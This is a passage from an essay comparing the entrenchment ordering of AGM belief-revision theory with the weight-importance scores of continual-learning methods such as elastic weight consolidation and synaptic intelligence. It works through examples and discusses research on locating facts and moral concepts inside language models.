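The three methods perform surprisingly similarly, given how differently they compute their scores. In *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning*, Benzing (2020) argues that this is because synaptic intelligence and memory-aware synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information in practice.

For synaptic intelligence, the reason is the noise in ordinary training. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, which gives g + σ, the true gradient plus noise. The weight moves in proportion to g + σ, so its real contribution to lowering the loss is g(g + σ), which averages to g². But the usual code multiplies the movement by the same noisy gradient that caused it. The result is (g + σ)², which averages to g² plus the average of σ². Zenke and colleagues had warned that noise would make the scores too large.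 Benzing measured the effect and found that the part due to noise was five to six times the size of the genuine part.

A score made mostly of squared noisy gradients is close to the Fisher information, which is an average of squared gradients. The square root comes from Adam, the optimizer both researchers used. Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. The contributions to the score then behave like v/√v, which is √v.

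Benzing tested this by splitting the score in two. One variant estimated the gradient from a second, independent batch, which removes the bias. The other kept only the bias, multiplying each weight's movement by pure noise.

| Score | Scrambled digits | Six sets of ten CIFAR classes |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic intelligence as published | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| Bias removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Bias only | 97.2% | 75.1% |

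The version based on pure noise did as well as the original or slightly better, and the faithful version did worse. If the method worked for the reason its inventors gave, the noise version should have failed. In the method as people run it, the score therefore mostly doesn't measure how much a weight has contributed to past success.

If the network puts nearly all its probability on one answer, the memory-aware synapses score is roughly proportional to the average absolute gradient. The Fisher information is the average squared gradient. When gradients follow a bell curve centred near zero, their average absolute value is a fixed fraction of the square root of their average square, so the score is roughly proportional to the square root of the Fisher information. Benzing found correlations between these two quantities of about 0.9 on the scrambled digits and nearly 1 on the photographs.

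The unification has limits, several of which Benzing pointed out himself. It requires confident predictions. In the one-weight network from earlier, applying memory-aware synapses to the output probabilities gives a score of 2|2p − 1|p(1 − p). This is zero when p is 0.5, exactly where the Fisher information is at its highest, so for undecided cases the two scores are opposed. (The published code applies the method to the raw outputs before they become probabilities. Benzing reported that this version performs equally well and is also related to the Fisher information.)

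For synaptic intelligence, the result depends on the training procedure. If the network is trained with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the score follows the sum of squared gradients over the whole run rather than its square root. Larger batches reduce the noise that the match depends on. At a batch size of 2,048, synaptic intelligence's accuracy on the photographs fell from 74.4 to 70.0 percent, while Benzing's variant, which was designed to measure the squared gradients directly, stayed at 74.4. A strong importance penalty also weakens the match. The correlation dropped on the later photograph tasks and returned to nearly 1 when Benzing set the penalty to zero. The evidence comes from fairly small networks on two benchmarks.

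Benzing also knew of no theoretical reason why the square root should be the right score. Taking square roots leaves the order of individual weights unchanged, but the penalty sums over many weights, and the order of combinations can change. Suppose one change moves a single weight with a Fisher score of 9 by one unit, and another moves two weights with scores of 4 by one unit each. The Fisher scores penalize the first change more, 9 against 8, while their square roots penalize it less, 3 against 4. Penalties built from the two scores performed about equally on Benzing's benchmarks. Both reached 97.1 percent on the digits, and on the photographs the Fisher information reached 73.1 percent and its square root 73.5 percent.

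## Can a single weight be entrenched as a belief is?

The most literal version of the analogy replaces sentences with weights and entrenchment with importance scores. This version can be tested against the five postulates for entrenchment.

### The postulates applied to weights

Transitivity holds, but only because the scores are numbers, and any numerical ranking is transitive. The scores also make any two weights comparable, a property that had to be proved for sentences from the first three postulates.

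Under the dominance postulate, if p implies q, then p is at most as entrenched as q. A weight is a number such as 0.37, and one number doesn't imply another, so the postulate rules out no ranking of weights. A defender of the analogy could replace implication with dependence between weights. Suppose a signal passes through weight u and then through weight v. Setting either to zero makes the output zero, so losing one makes the other useless. If this counts as each implying the other, dominance requires u and v to be equally entrenched. But their importance scores can differ by a factor of 81, as an example below shows.

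Conjunctiveness doesn't apply to weights either, because no weight is the conjunction of two others. Statements about weights, such as "u stays within 0.1 of its old value", can imply one another and be joined with "and", but ranking those statements would no longer be ranking weights. It leads towards a different proposal, which ranks a network's judgments by how hard they are to overturn.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions models built on belief bases, which are sets of beliefs that need not contain everything that follows from them. A network's weights look more like a base than a full belief set, because all of the network's outputs derive from them. But the members of a base are still sentences, so the problem with dominance and conjunctiveness remains.

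Minimality connects whether an agent believes a sentence to whether that sentence ranks at the bottom. A weight has a rank, but nothing that corresponds to being believed or not. One could count weights with a score of zero as "not believed", for example a weight leading into a hidden unit that never switched on for any old input, but Minimality would then be true by definition. Such a weight still has a value that may change the output on some new input, whereas a sentence outside the belief set contributes nothing to what the agent believes.

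Under maximality, only logical truths can hold the top rank. A network has finitely many weights, so at least one must have the highest score, and to meet this condition it would have to be immovable by any training. But the penalty for moving it is finite, so a strong enough new loss will move it. Engineers can freeze a weight, and the closest counterpart in logic is a belief that an agent refuses to withdraw although it is not a logical truth. According to the encyclopedia, some logicians allow for such beliefs and therefore doubt that contraction must always succeed.

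### Networks that agree on every case

An ordering could fail the postulates and still tell us something about what a network is committed to. It would at least have to make some difference to what the network does, now or after more training. Consider a network with one input x, two weights and the output

v · relu(u · x)

where relu leaves a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero. Let u, v and x all be 1, and treat the output as the centre of a bell curve with variance 1, so that a weight's Fisher score is the squared slope of the output with respect to it. Both slopes are 1, and so are both scores. Now multiply u by 3 and divide v by 3. Every output stays the same, for any x, because relu(3ux) is 3 · relu(ux). But the slope with respect to u falls to 1/3 and the slope with respect to v rises to 3.

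| u | v | Output at x = 1 | Fisher score of u | Fisher score of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/9 | 9 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1/9 |

In the second network v outranks u by a factor of 81, and in the third u outranks v by the same factor, although the two networks give the same output for every input. The same rescaling works for any hidden ReLU unit in a larger network. Memory-aware synapses uses unsquared slopes, so its ratios are 9 instead of 81, but the ranking still reverses. Synaptic intelligence scores depend on the training path, so the final weights don't determine them.

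This is not yet an objection, since Abe and Bob also had the same beliefs but different orderings, and their orderings made a difference once they received new information. To test whether the networks in the table differ in this way, suppose that a new task calls for an output of 2 at x = 1, with a loss of ½(output − 2)², and that elastic weight consolidation protects the old weights with λ = 1. The first network does best with u and v both at about 1.32, and the second with u at about 3.97 and v at 0.44. All three networks end up with an output of 1.75.

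This happens because the Fisher score of u shrinks by a factor of 9 when u triples, while the squared distance u has to move for the same effect grows by a factor of 9, so the penalty for corresponding changes is identical. When training reaches the minimum in this example, the opposite rankings make no difference to what the network retains or loses. In larger networks with several good solutions, training could still take the three to different places.

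A defender could rank weights by a score that accounts for their size, such as the Fisher score times the square of the weight. Then u and v tie in all three networks. But none of the three methods uses this score, and it would always rank a weight of zero last, however much changing that weight would harm performance on the old task.

### One weight, many judgments

Another difficulty is that a weight rarely contributes to only one judgment. In a distributed representation, each weight affects many outputs, and each output depends on many weights.

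Suppose a network rates lying at a + b and theft at a − b, and calls an act wrong if its rating is above zero. With a at 3 and b at 1, the ratings are 4 and 2. Raising b by 2 or more makes the network stop calling theft wrong, and lowering it by 4 or more makes it stop calling lying wrong. So b supports the judgment about lying and works against the one about theft. If the old data contain equally many cases of lying and theft, and the ratings are again the centres of bell curves with variance 1, both weights have a Fisher score of 1. These scores don't show that there are two judgments or that the one about theft is closer to failing.

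Sharing of this kind also makes later training hard to undo. Konduru (2026) argues in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* that nobody can reliably reverse an update to shared weights without a saved copy of the old ones. Konduru also describes an exception, in which engineers freeze the original network and train a new behaviour into a separate set of added weights. Removing these weights then removes the behaviour exactly. Such a set corresponds to one behaviour because someone built it that way, but the importance scores are meant for networks without this separation.

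### Storing a fact in one place and changing it in another

If weights were entrenched as beliefs are, the weights that store a fact should determine how easily the network gives it up. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested something close to this for whole layers of GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, using 652 simple facts that it completed correctly.

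Hase and colleagues used causal tracing to locate a fact. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the subject's name, which in this case lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then runs the noisy prompt again, restores the model's original internal activity in a few neighbouring layers, and records how much of the lost probability comes back. A large recovery means that those layers carry the fact. Hase and colleagues then used ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They tried this at nine different layers and compared its success with the tracing results for the same fact and layer.

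The tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed. At layer 6, where users of ROME normally edit this model, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. Hase and colleagues suggested that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

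A ceiling effect may account for part of this result, since ROME achieved over 96 percent of the possible change at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, and three other editing methods. Across all combinations of task and method, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The evidence covers short English prompts about facts, in two models that are small by current standards.

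In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) reached a similar result for truthfulness, which is nearer to a value. Earlier work had attributed truthfulness to 16 of a language model's 1,024 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones). When Wang and Veitch adjusted the activity of these heads with the method from that work, the model's answers improved far more than when they adjusted 16 random heads. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads did about as well as the selected ones, and about as well as an edit to all the heads. Editing a single head was enough for 5 of the 24 they picked at random. The selected heads kept only a slight lead on multiple-choice questions.

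An entrenched belief is hard to lose in any way. A high importance score on one weight discourages changes to that weight, but these experiments suggest that a network can usually lose a commitment in many other ways. The importance penalty may prevent a good number of these losses because it covers all the weights at once, but that protection comes from the penalty as a whole, not from any one weight's score.

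### The search for moral neurons

Some of the researchers who have looked for the components behind moral judgments report finding them. In *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer everyday questions while following a description of a value, such as conservation or openness to change, or of its opposite. They selected the neurons active at least 3 percentage points more often under one description than under the other. Amplifying the neurons selected for one description and suppressing those selected for the other shifted the values expressed in the model's answers. In nearly every comparison, the shift was stronger than with neurons found by three other methods.

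By Wang and Veitch's standard, this shows that the neurons can change the model's values, but not that the values are located in them. Some of the neurons found in such searches are also hard to connect with any value. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists a neuron for words about hardship and injustice, but also one for mentions of the video-game character Scorpion and one for loans and mortgages. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) distinguishes what a neuron's activity is about, which its label describes, from whether the neuron is responsible for the model's moral output, which only an intervention can show. *Following the Whispers of Values* (2025), which searched for neurons behind national social values, says that it has only begun to study their causal role.

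Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) give better evidence for localisation in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They studied 14 models and found a separate direction in the models' internal activity for each of five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They also broke the activity down into simpler features, including one group for physical suffering and another for emotional distress. In 17 of 20 cases, pushing the activity along ten such features changed a model's answers to a moral questionnaire at least as much as pushing it along the full direction. So moral concepts have a structure that researchers can find and use, but each direction is a pattern across many units, and many weights help to produce it. Yu and colleagues call the concepts "distributed, layered, and partly disentangled."

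It is unclear how much of this machinery is specifically moral. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) first found the ten attention heads in each of 14 models that seemed most involved in moral answers. They then wrote pairs of phrases that differ in a moral standard, such as comforting or mocking a crying child, and pairs that differ in some other norm, such as inspecting or forgetting a tent before a camping trip. Five people rated the pairs without knowing which kind each was meant to be. If the heads were specifically moral, they should have contributed more to the answers on the moral pairs. When the prompt included the word "morally", the heads' share of the effect was the same for both kinds of pair (ratio 1.00, confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without the word, the ratio was 0.90.

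The models do rely on these heads. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a standard collection of moral test cases, removing them reduced the gap between the models' ratings of acceptable and unacceptable acts by 37 to 39 percent. Removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent. The heads therefore localise a capacity to evaluate, but it is a general one that handles prudence and manners as well as morals. As with the weights that several digit tasks shared, a high importance score for these heads would not show which use produced it.

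Liga and colleagues did find a small effect specific to morality. In four Llama models, they switched off the variation in the 25 neurons per layer that had responded most differently to moral pairs. This weakened the moral judgments by 5 to 9 percent and barely changed the others. But information about which norm was at stake was easy to find throughout the network. A simple classifier could identify the norm in 83 percent of cases from the output of either the ten selected heads or ten random heads, compared with 20 percent by guessing.

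Removing a component tests whether the network uses it, while editing it tests whether the network can be changed there. The two tests can give different results, as they seem to in these studies. The editing results are more relevant to this comparison because entrenchment is about resistance to change.

### Each weight as a classifier

The best case for the literal reading is a mathematical result. In *Continual learning with the neural tangent ensemble*, Benjamin, Pehle and Daruwalla (2024) showed that under certain conditions a network with N weights is equivalent to an ensemble of N classifiers, one for each weight. Each classifier assigns its own probabilities to the answers, and the network's output is a weighted average of those probabilities.

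Start from a network with known outputs p₀(y | x) and move each weight i by a small amount Δ_i. Let z be the sum of the absolute values of these movements. For small movements the new output is approximately

Σ_i (|Δ_i| / z) · p_i(y | x)

where the classifier that belongs to weight i is

p_i(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · (1 + z · sign(Δ_i) · ∂ log p₀(y | x) / ∂θ_i)

The fractions |Δ_i| / z add up to 1, so they can serve as the classifiers' shares of the vote. Each classifier's probabilities also add up to 1 across the possible answers.

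Suppose a network with two weights gives an act a 0.5 probability of being "wrong", and the log-probability of "wrong" rises with each weight at a slope of 0.5. Training raises the first weight by 0.15 and lowers the second by 0.05, so z, the total size of the movements, is 0.2. The first classifier gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 · (1 + 0.1) = 0.55 and counts for three quarters of the average. The second gives it 0.45 and counts for one quarter. The weighted average is 0.525, which matches the exact output of a logistic network after the same movements to three decimal places.

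Benjamin and colleagues then treated each share as a posterior probability, a measure of how well the data so far support the classifier. By Bayes' rule, each new example multiplies a classifier's share by the probability the classifier had assigned to the correct answer, and all the shares are then rescaled to add up to 1. This is nearly the same as ordinary training on one example at a time. Because the order of multiplication doesn't matter, a network that learned in exactly this way would end up the same whether it was trained on its tasks one after another or mixed together, so it would have no catastrophic forgetting.

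On this account, a weight is much more like a belief. It counts for or against an answer in every case, and evidence raises or lowers its standing. The theory also made predictions that held up in experiments on scrambled digits. Momentum, a common technique that carries earlier updates forward, increased forgetting of the first task. Wider networks forgot less, unless they were trained with the Adam optimizer.

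The equivalence depends on lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the slopes in the formula stay the same throughout. Otherwise, the classifiers themselves change during training. The slopes stay exactly the same only in certain networks of infinite width, and in real networks they drift. When Benjamin and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits using the slopes from the start of training, those slopes soon stopped resembling the current ones, and performance collapsed. They could still treat the network as a panel by letting the classifiers change during training, but a weight's share then no longer summarizes how well one fixed classifier has done. Bayes' rule also gives the best shares only if the classifiers are independent, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that a network's weights are not.

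Even under lazy training, the shares are not importance scores. A weight has a large share if it has moved far from its starting point, and a high Fisher score if the output is sensitive to it. Benjamin and colleagues connect the two only loosely, by suggesting that elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence work because they keep the classifiers from changing much. The shares also fail the rescaling test. If u and v in the earlier network each move by 0.1, each has a 50 percent share. In the version with u tripled and v divided by three, u moves by 0.3 and v by 0.033 for the same change in output, which gives u a 90 percent share.

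A classifier with a large share would not be a commitment to anything in particular either, because it gives probabilities for every case the network could meet, whether about lying, theft or parking. All the classifiers also start from the same p₀. Finding out whether the network is committed to the wrongness of lying requires adding up the classifiers' votes.

### Generative entrenchment

Another sense of "entrenched" fits weights better. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt used the term generative entrenchment for the way a feature of an evolved system resists change because much else depends on it. The genetic code is an example. A mutation that altered the code would change nearly every protein at once, and hardly any organism would survive that. The code would be entrenched even if it were not optimal, because later developments have built on it.

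An importance score measures dependence of roughly this kind. It also resembles Gärdenfors's reason for keeping laws of nature, which is that many of an agent's explanations depend on them. But explanations depend on a law because of its content. The agent can cite this as a reason for keeping the law, and others can dispute it. A single weight has no such content, so if a weight that helps the network condemn torture has a high score because grammar also depends on it, the judgment about torture is protected only by accident. Generative entrenchment leaves out both the content of a commitment and the reasons for it.

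Wimsatt's concept of entrenchment also fits weights only loosely. An organism with a damaged genetic code dies, so selection preserves the code in every generation. Ordinary further training has no such check, so a weight that much depends on can change as freely as any other. Weights become entrenched in Wimsatt's sense only when something keeps testing the old abilities or when an engineer instead adds a penalty for changing important weights, as in elastic weight consolidation.

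## Can the penalty as a whole rank a network's judgments?

The importance penalty assigns a number to every complete setting of the weights, much as Spohn's ranking functions assign one to every possible world. A stronger version of the analogy therefore treats each setting as a possible world and its penalty as that world's rank.

At any one setting, a judgment is either true or false. Its cost of overturning is the lowest penalty among the settings where it is false:

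cost(p) = min { penalty(θ) : p is false at θ }

If no setting of the weights makes p false, the minimum penalty for making p false is infinite. Because weights vary continuously, the penalties sometimes approach a lowest value that no setting reaches, and that value then counts as the minimum. One judgment is at most as entrenched as another if its minimum penalty is no higher. The following argument is derived from the definitions of the two theories and is not a published theorem.

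### Checking the postulates

Transitivity holds because costs are numbers. For dominance, suppose that p implies q, meaning that no setting makes p true and q false. Then every setting where q fails is also one where p fails. The search for the cheapest failure of p covers all the failures of q and perhaps more, so p cannot cost more than q. For conjunctiveness, "p and q" is false wherever at least one of the two is false, so

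cost(p ∧ q) = the smaller of cost(p) and cost(q)

This is exactly what the postulates require of a conjunction, and what a ranking by probability fails to deliver.

Minimality depends on what counts as the belief set. The natural choice is the set of judgments that are true at every setting with zero penalty. If every weight has a score above zero, θ* is the only such setting, and the belief set contains every judgment true of the present network. Apart from borderline cases, falsifying one of these judgments requires a penalty above zero, and falsifying any other judgment requires none. Maximality also holds, because every setting has a finite penalty, so only a judgment that no setting falsifies can be assigned an infinite one. Such judgments take the place of logical truths.

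The settings with a penalty of at most c satisfy

(λ/2) · Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ*_i)² ≤ c

and form an ellipsoid centred on θ*. Its half-width along weight i is √(2c / (λF_i)), so it is narrow along weights with high scores and wide along the others. As c grows, the ellipsoids nest inside one another and play the part of Grove's spheres. The cost of a judgment is the value of c at which the growing ellipsoid first touches a setting where the judgment fails.

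The proofs of transitivity, dominance and conjunctiveness do not use the importance scores, so any penalty satisfies these postulates, even one with random scores. As with Ruth and Frank, the postulates only require a ranking to be coherent. Satisfying them is therefore no evidence that the Fisher information ranks a network's judgments correctly.

### A judge with two weights

Suppose a network gives each act the rating θ·x = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and classifies the act as wrong if the rating is above zero. Here x₁ measures how much the act harms someone, and x₂ measures how far it breaks a promise, with negative values if it keeps one. In the old data, half the cases were (2, 1) and half were (2, −1). If the rating is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, each weight's Fisher score is the average square of its input. The score is therefore 4 for the harm weight and 1 for the promise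 weight, whatever the values of the weights.

To overturn the judgment that an act x is wrong, the weights have to change enough to bring its rating down from m = θ*·x to zero. In the cheapest change, a further small drop in the rating must add the same penalty whichever weight produces it, since otherwise one could save by shifting work to the cheaper weight. This makes each weight move in proportion to x_i / F_i. Writing s for Σ_i x_i² / F_i, the change in weight i is −(m/s) · x_i / F_i, and putting these changes into the penalty gives

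cost = λm² / (2s)

or, in matrix notation, λ(θ*·x)² / (2 xᵀF⁻¹x). The numerator grows with how clearly the network makes the judgment, and the denominator with how cheaply the weights can affect it. The table shows the costs for two networks with λ at 1.

| Judgment | Cost with θ* = (1, 1) | Cost with θ* = (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| A: an act that only harms, (1, 0), is wrong | 2 | 2 |
| B: an act that only breaks a promise, (0, 1), is wrong | 0.5 | 4.5 |
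| C: an act that does both, (1, 1), is wrong | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| A and B together | 0.5 | 2 |

A and B together entail C, because two positive weights have a positive sum. Dominance therefore requires the penalty for giving up C to be at least as large as the penalty for giving up the conjunction of A and B, and it is in both networks. In the first network, the penalty for giving up C is smaller than the penalty for giving up A, which dominance allows because A alone does not entail C.

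In the second network, the penalty for B is more than twice the penalty for A, although the weight B depends on has only a quarter of the importance score. This is because B's rating is three times as high, and the penalty grows with the square of the rating. Ranking A and B by importance score alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Changing λ multiplies every penalty by the same number, so it doesn't affect the order.

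The contraction rule also works here. In the first network, the change that withdraws C with the smallest penalty lowers θ₁ by 0.4 and θ₂ by 1.6, to (0.6, −0.6). The contracted belief set contains the judgments that are true both there and at (1, 1), so it keeps A and loses B. The rule with the disjunction gives the same answer. The penalty for giving up "C or A" is 2.5, more than the 1.6 for C, so A stays. The penalty for giving up "C or B" is 1.6, the same as for C, so B is lost.

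More generally, when the network loses its judgment about x with the smallest possible penalty, its rating of another act y falls by m · (xᵀF⁻¹y) / s. The product xᵀF⁻¹y measures how strongly the two judgments are linked. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno, Pradier and colleagues, 2022) uses something very close to this product to find the training examples responsible for a trained network's errors. The simplest version of its method nudges the weights towards the right answers, in a direction given by the gradient and the inverse of the Fisher matrix. A training example conflicts with the correction if the nudge makes its label less probable.

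They then remove the influence of the most harmful examples to approximate the network that training without those examples would have produced. This resembles contraction, but it removes evidence for a judgment rather than the judgment itself, which may survive on other evidence. AGM contraction does not distinguish the two, because it starts from the sentence to be removed.

The smallest penalty that overturns a judgment also passes the rescaling test that individual parameter scores failed. In all three versions of v · relu(u · x), overturning the judgment that the output at x = 1 is above 0.5 requires a penalty of about 0.086, although the parameter scores rank u and v differently across the versions.

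### Where the ranking goes wrong

Weights with a score of zero cause the most obvious problem. Suppose no old case had involved a promise, so that the scores were 4 and 0. The network could then change θ₂ by any amount without penalty. Overturning B would incur no penalty, and neither would overturning C, because a negative enough θ₂ outweighs any amount of harm. Only A would keep its penalty of 2. By the definition above, C is not in the network's belief set, although the network outputs C clearly and an important weight supports it.

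One could defend this result by saying that the network has no opinion about promises, since the old task gave it no grounds for one. But the same thing happens to a lesser degree whenever a score is merely low. With scores of 4 and 0.01, the penalty for C is only 0.02. The least protected weights supporting a judgment roughly limit the penalty for overturning it, and most weights may have very low scores, as the long tail of Fisher scores in one image-recognition network showed.

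Another oddity is that maximality gives the top rank to any claim the architecture cannot falsify. Compare harming someone to keep a promise, (1, −1), with breaking a promise to help someone, (−1, 1). Their ratings are θ₁ − θ₂ and θ₂ − θ₁, so at most one can be above zero, and no training could make this network classify both acts as wrong. A strict moralist may well think both acts are wrong, yet for this network the claim that they are not both wrong counts as a logical truth. Adding a few hidden units would turn that claim into an ordinary judgment that training could overturn.

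The diagonal approximation distorts the penalties. Suppose harm and promise-breaking usually occurred together in the old cases, so that the full Fisher matrix for their two weights has 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 off the diagonal. Let θ* be (3, −1), and let D be the judgment that harming someone to keep a promise, coded as (1, −1), is wrong.

| Judgment | Rating | Cost with the diagonal only | Cost with the full matrix |
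|---|---|---|---|
| C: an act that harms and breaks a promise is wrong | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| D: an act that harms but keeps a promise is wrong | 4 | 4 | 0.4 |

The order reverses because the diagonal doesn't record which inputs occurred together. The old cases provide much evidence about acts like the one in C and very little about acts like the one in D, but the diagonal underestimates how hard the judgment about C is to overturn and overestimates it for D. Both rankings satisfy the postulates, so checking the postulates would not reveal this kind of error.

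The effect grows with the size of the network. For a real network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights replaces x, and the formula for the minimum penalty becomes an approximation that holds for small changes. If the output is a single number at the centre of a bell curve, F_i is the average of the squared gradients. Each weight with a non-zero score then contributes exactly 1 to the average value of s over the old cases. In a network with a million such weights, s averages a million, so the minimum penalty for a given rating is typically tiny. The change that incurs it is spread thinly over all the weights, and the diagonal penalty is small because it treats each small movement as unrelated to the others. With the full matrix, s cannot average more than the number of old cases.

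I think the most serious limit would remain even with a perfect penalty, because the judgments are statements about the network's outputs, and the construction respects the logic of those statements. One network can output both that all lies are wrong and that Anna's lie was fine, so dominance does not relate its answers to the two questions. Suppose the two-weight judge received the general question about lying as (1, 0) and the question about Anna's lie as (0, 1). With θ* at (1, 1), overturning the general judgment would incur a penalty of 2, and overturning the one about Anna would incur a penalty of 0.5. Dominance would rule out this ordering for an AGM agent.

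### Belief sets made of inputs

*Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) connects networks and AGM theory in another way, by treating the inputs as possible worlds. The results cover what Aravanis calls binary networks, in which every input is 0 or 1 and a threshold turns the output into 0 or 1. The weights can take any value. A network with several outputs counts as several networks with one output each.

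Three inputs a, b and c, each on or off, give eight possible worlds. The network's belief set contains whatever is true in every world to which it answers 1. If the network learns to answer 1 when at least two inputs are on, its belief set is therefore "at least two of a, b and c are true". This is closer to a concept than a belief, because a network can recognise lies without being committed to the claim that anyone is lying.

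As training changes the weights, the network's answers change, and so does the belief set. Aravanis builds on an earlier theorem that every update of the weights amounts to one revision followed by one contraction. Both operations are "full-meet", which means they treat all worlds outside the belief set as equally plausible. When new information contradicts the old beliefs, full-meet revision keeps only those that follow from the new information.

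An example shows why such a pair of operations always exists. Suppose the network answers 1 to the worlds r₁ and r₂ before an update, and to r₂ and r₃ after it. Revising by a sentence that is true only in r₂, then contracting by a sentence that is false only in r₃, gives the new belief set. The theorem is correct, but it redescribes the update without constraining it, because we choose the two sentences by looking at the network's new answers. The same method would work if those answers were random.

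Aravanis's new theorem is stronger because it uses the same two operations throughout training, lexicographic revision and moderate contraction, and both satisfy the standard postulates for repeated belief change. Lexicographic revision makes every world where the new sentence is true more plausible than every world where it is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. Moderate contraction is its counterpart.

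This theorem assumes that, for any three stages of training in order, every input on which the second and third stages disagree is also one on which the first and third disagree. Since there are only two possible answers, this means that the network's answer to each input changes at most once during training. In the standard case of catastrophic forgetting, the network at first gets an input wrong, then learns it, and later forgets it, so its answer changes twice. The theorem therefore does not apply to the case that importance penalties exist to prevent.

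Aravanis acknowledges that nothing guarantees the condition but says it tends to hold in practice, and gives two examples. In the first, a network with 100 hidden units learned the "at least two" function. Over four stages, it output 1 for all eight inputs, then for seven, six and finally four, while its accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent. The example satisfies the condition, but each belief set contained the one before it, so the network never had to give up a belief.

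The second network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using 30 images, each reduced to a 10-by-10 grid of black or white pixels. Its accuracy rose from 43 to 97 percent over five stages, and Aravanis reports that the condition held. But a hundred binary pixels allow more than 10³⁰ inputs, so nobody could check the belief sets in full.

The proof also starts from an order in which all the worlds outside the first belief set are equally plausible. Any later differences in plausibility come from the sequence of answers, and the weights, gradients and loss play no part. We therefore cannot use the theorem to determine whether importance scores measure entrenchment. Aravanis suggests that the sentences in the construction stand in for the training signal, but leaves their exact relation to the training data to further work. If someone could work out those sentences from the data before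 the update, the theory would begin to predict what training does.

### Accepting new information by degrees

AGM revision requires an agent to accept new information fully and at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this requirement, known as Success, as the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision. It also fits training with an importance penalty poorly, because the penalty may keep the network from fully learning the new data.

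*Improvement Operators* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2008) relaxed the requirement. Under an improvement operator, new information becomes more plausible each time the agent receives it, and she believes it only after enough repetitions. A simple version adds 1 to the rank of every world where the information is false, then lowers all the ranks equally, if necessary, to make the lowest 0. Suppose Ruth hears twice that Anna's remark was not wrong.

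| World | Ruth's rank at first | After hearing it once | After hearing it twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lie, and wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not a lie, and not wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Not a lie, but wrong | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| A lie, but not wrong | 3 | 2 | 2 |

After the first time, she has no opinion on whether the remark was wrong. After the second, she believes it was neither wrong nor a lie.

The two-weight judge can behave similarly. Suppose it starts at θ* = (1, 1) with scores of 4 and 1, and is trained to rate acts that both harm and break a promise at −1, with the new loss ½(rating + 1)². With λ at 1, training ends at about (0.67, −0.33). The rating of these acts has fallen from 2 to 0.33, so the network still classifies them as wrong. But it no longer classifies acts that only break a promise as wrong, although the new data contained no such acts. The penalty at the new setting is 1.1, which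 is more than the minimum needed to overturn B but less than the minimum needed to overturn A or C, so A and C could not have failed.

If engineers centre the penalty on the new weights, keep the same scores and repeat the lesson, the rating falls to −0.41 and the network accepts the lesson. If they leave the penalty centred on (1, 1), repetition changes nothing, because the best compromise between the new loss and the penalty stays the same. Only the first procedure resembles an improvement operator, and only loosely, because moving the penalty's centre can change the order among the worlds where the new information is true. An improvement operator preserves that order.

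In Schwind, Inoue and colleagues, in *Iterated Belief Change as Learning*, improvement operators do the learning themselves, without a neural network.

Each possible world describes a case as a list of yes-or-no features. A positive example makes its own description more plausible and, to a lesser degree, those that differ from it in a few features. A negative example makes descriptions more plausible the further they are from it. The learner classifies a case as positive if its rank is below a threshold chosen to fit the data.

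Schwind and colleagues proved that the resulting classifier does not depend on the order of the training examples, so learning batches in sequence cannot cause the kind of forgetting seen in neural networks. On 58 standard datasets, it was about as accurate as Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier, and less accurate than neural networks. They suggest replacing their count of differing features with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how features vary together. The quadratic penalty with a full Fisher matrix is the same type of distance, applied to weights. In *Truth-Tracking by Iterated Belief Change*, Schwind, Everaere and Konieczny (2026) report that a class of improvement operators is certain to reach the truth if enough of the information it receives is correct.

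### Penalising changes in the output

Since judgments are statements about outputs, it may seem roundabout to protect them by holding the weights in place. Some methods penalise changes in the outputs directly. Functional regularisation, in its simplest form, keeps a list of reference inputs and adds to the new loss

(λ/2) · average over reference inputs x of (new output(x) − old output(x))²

Learning without forgetting is a related method that needs no old data. Before training on the new task, engineers run the old network on the new task's inputs and record its outputs for the old task. They then train the network to keep producing those outputs while it learns the new task.

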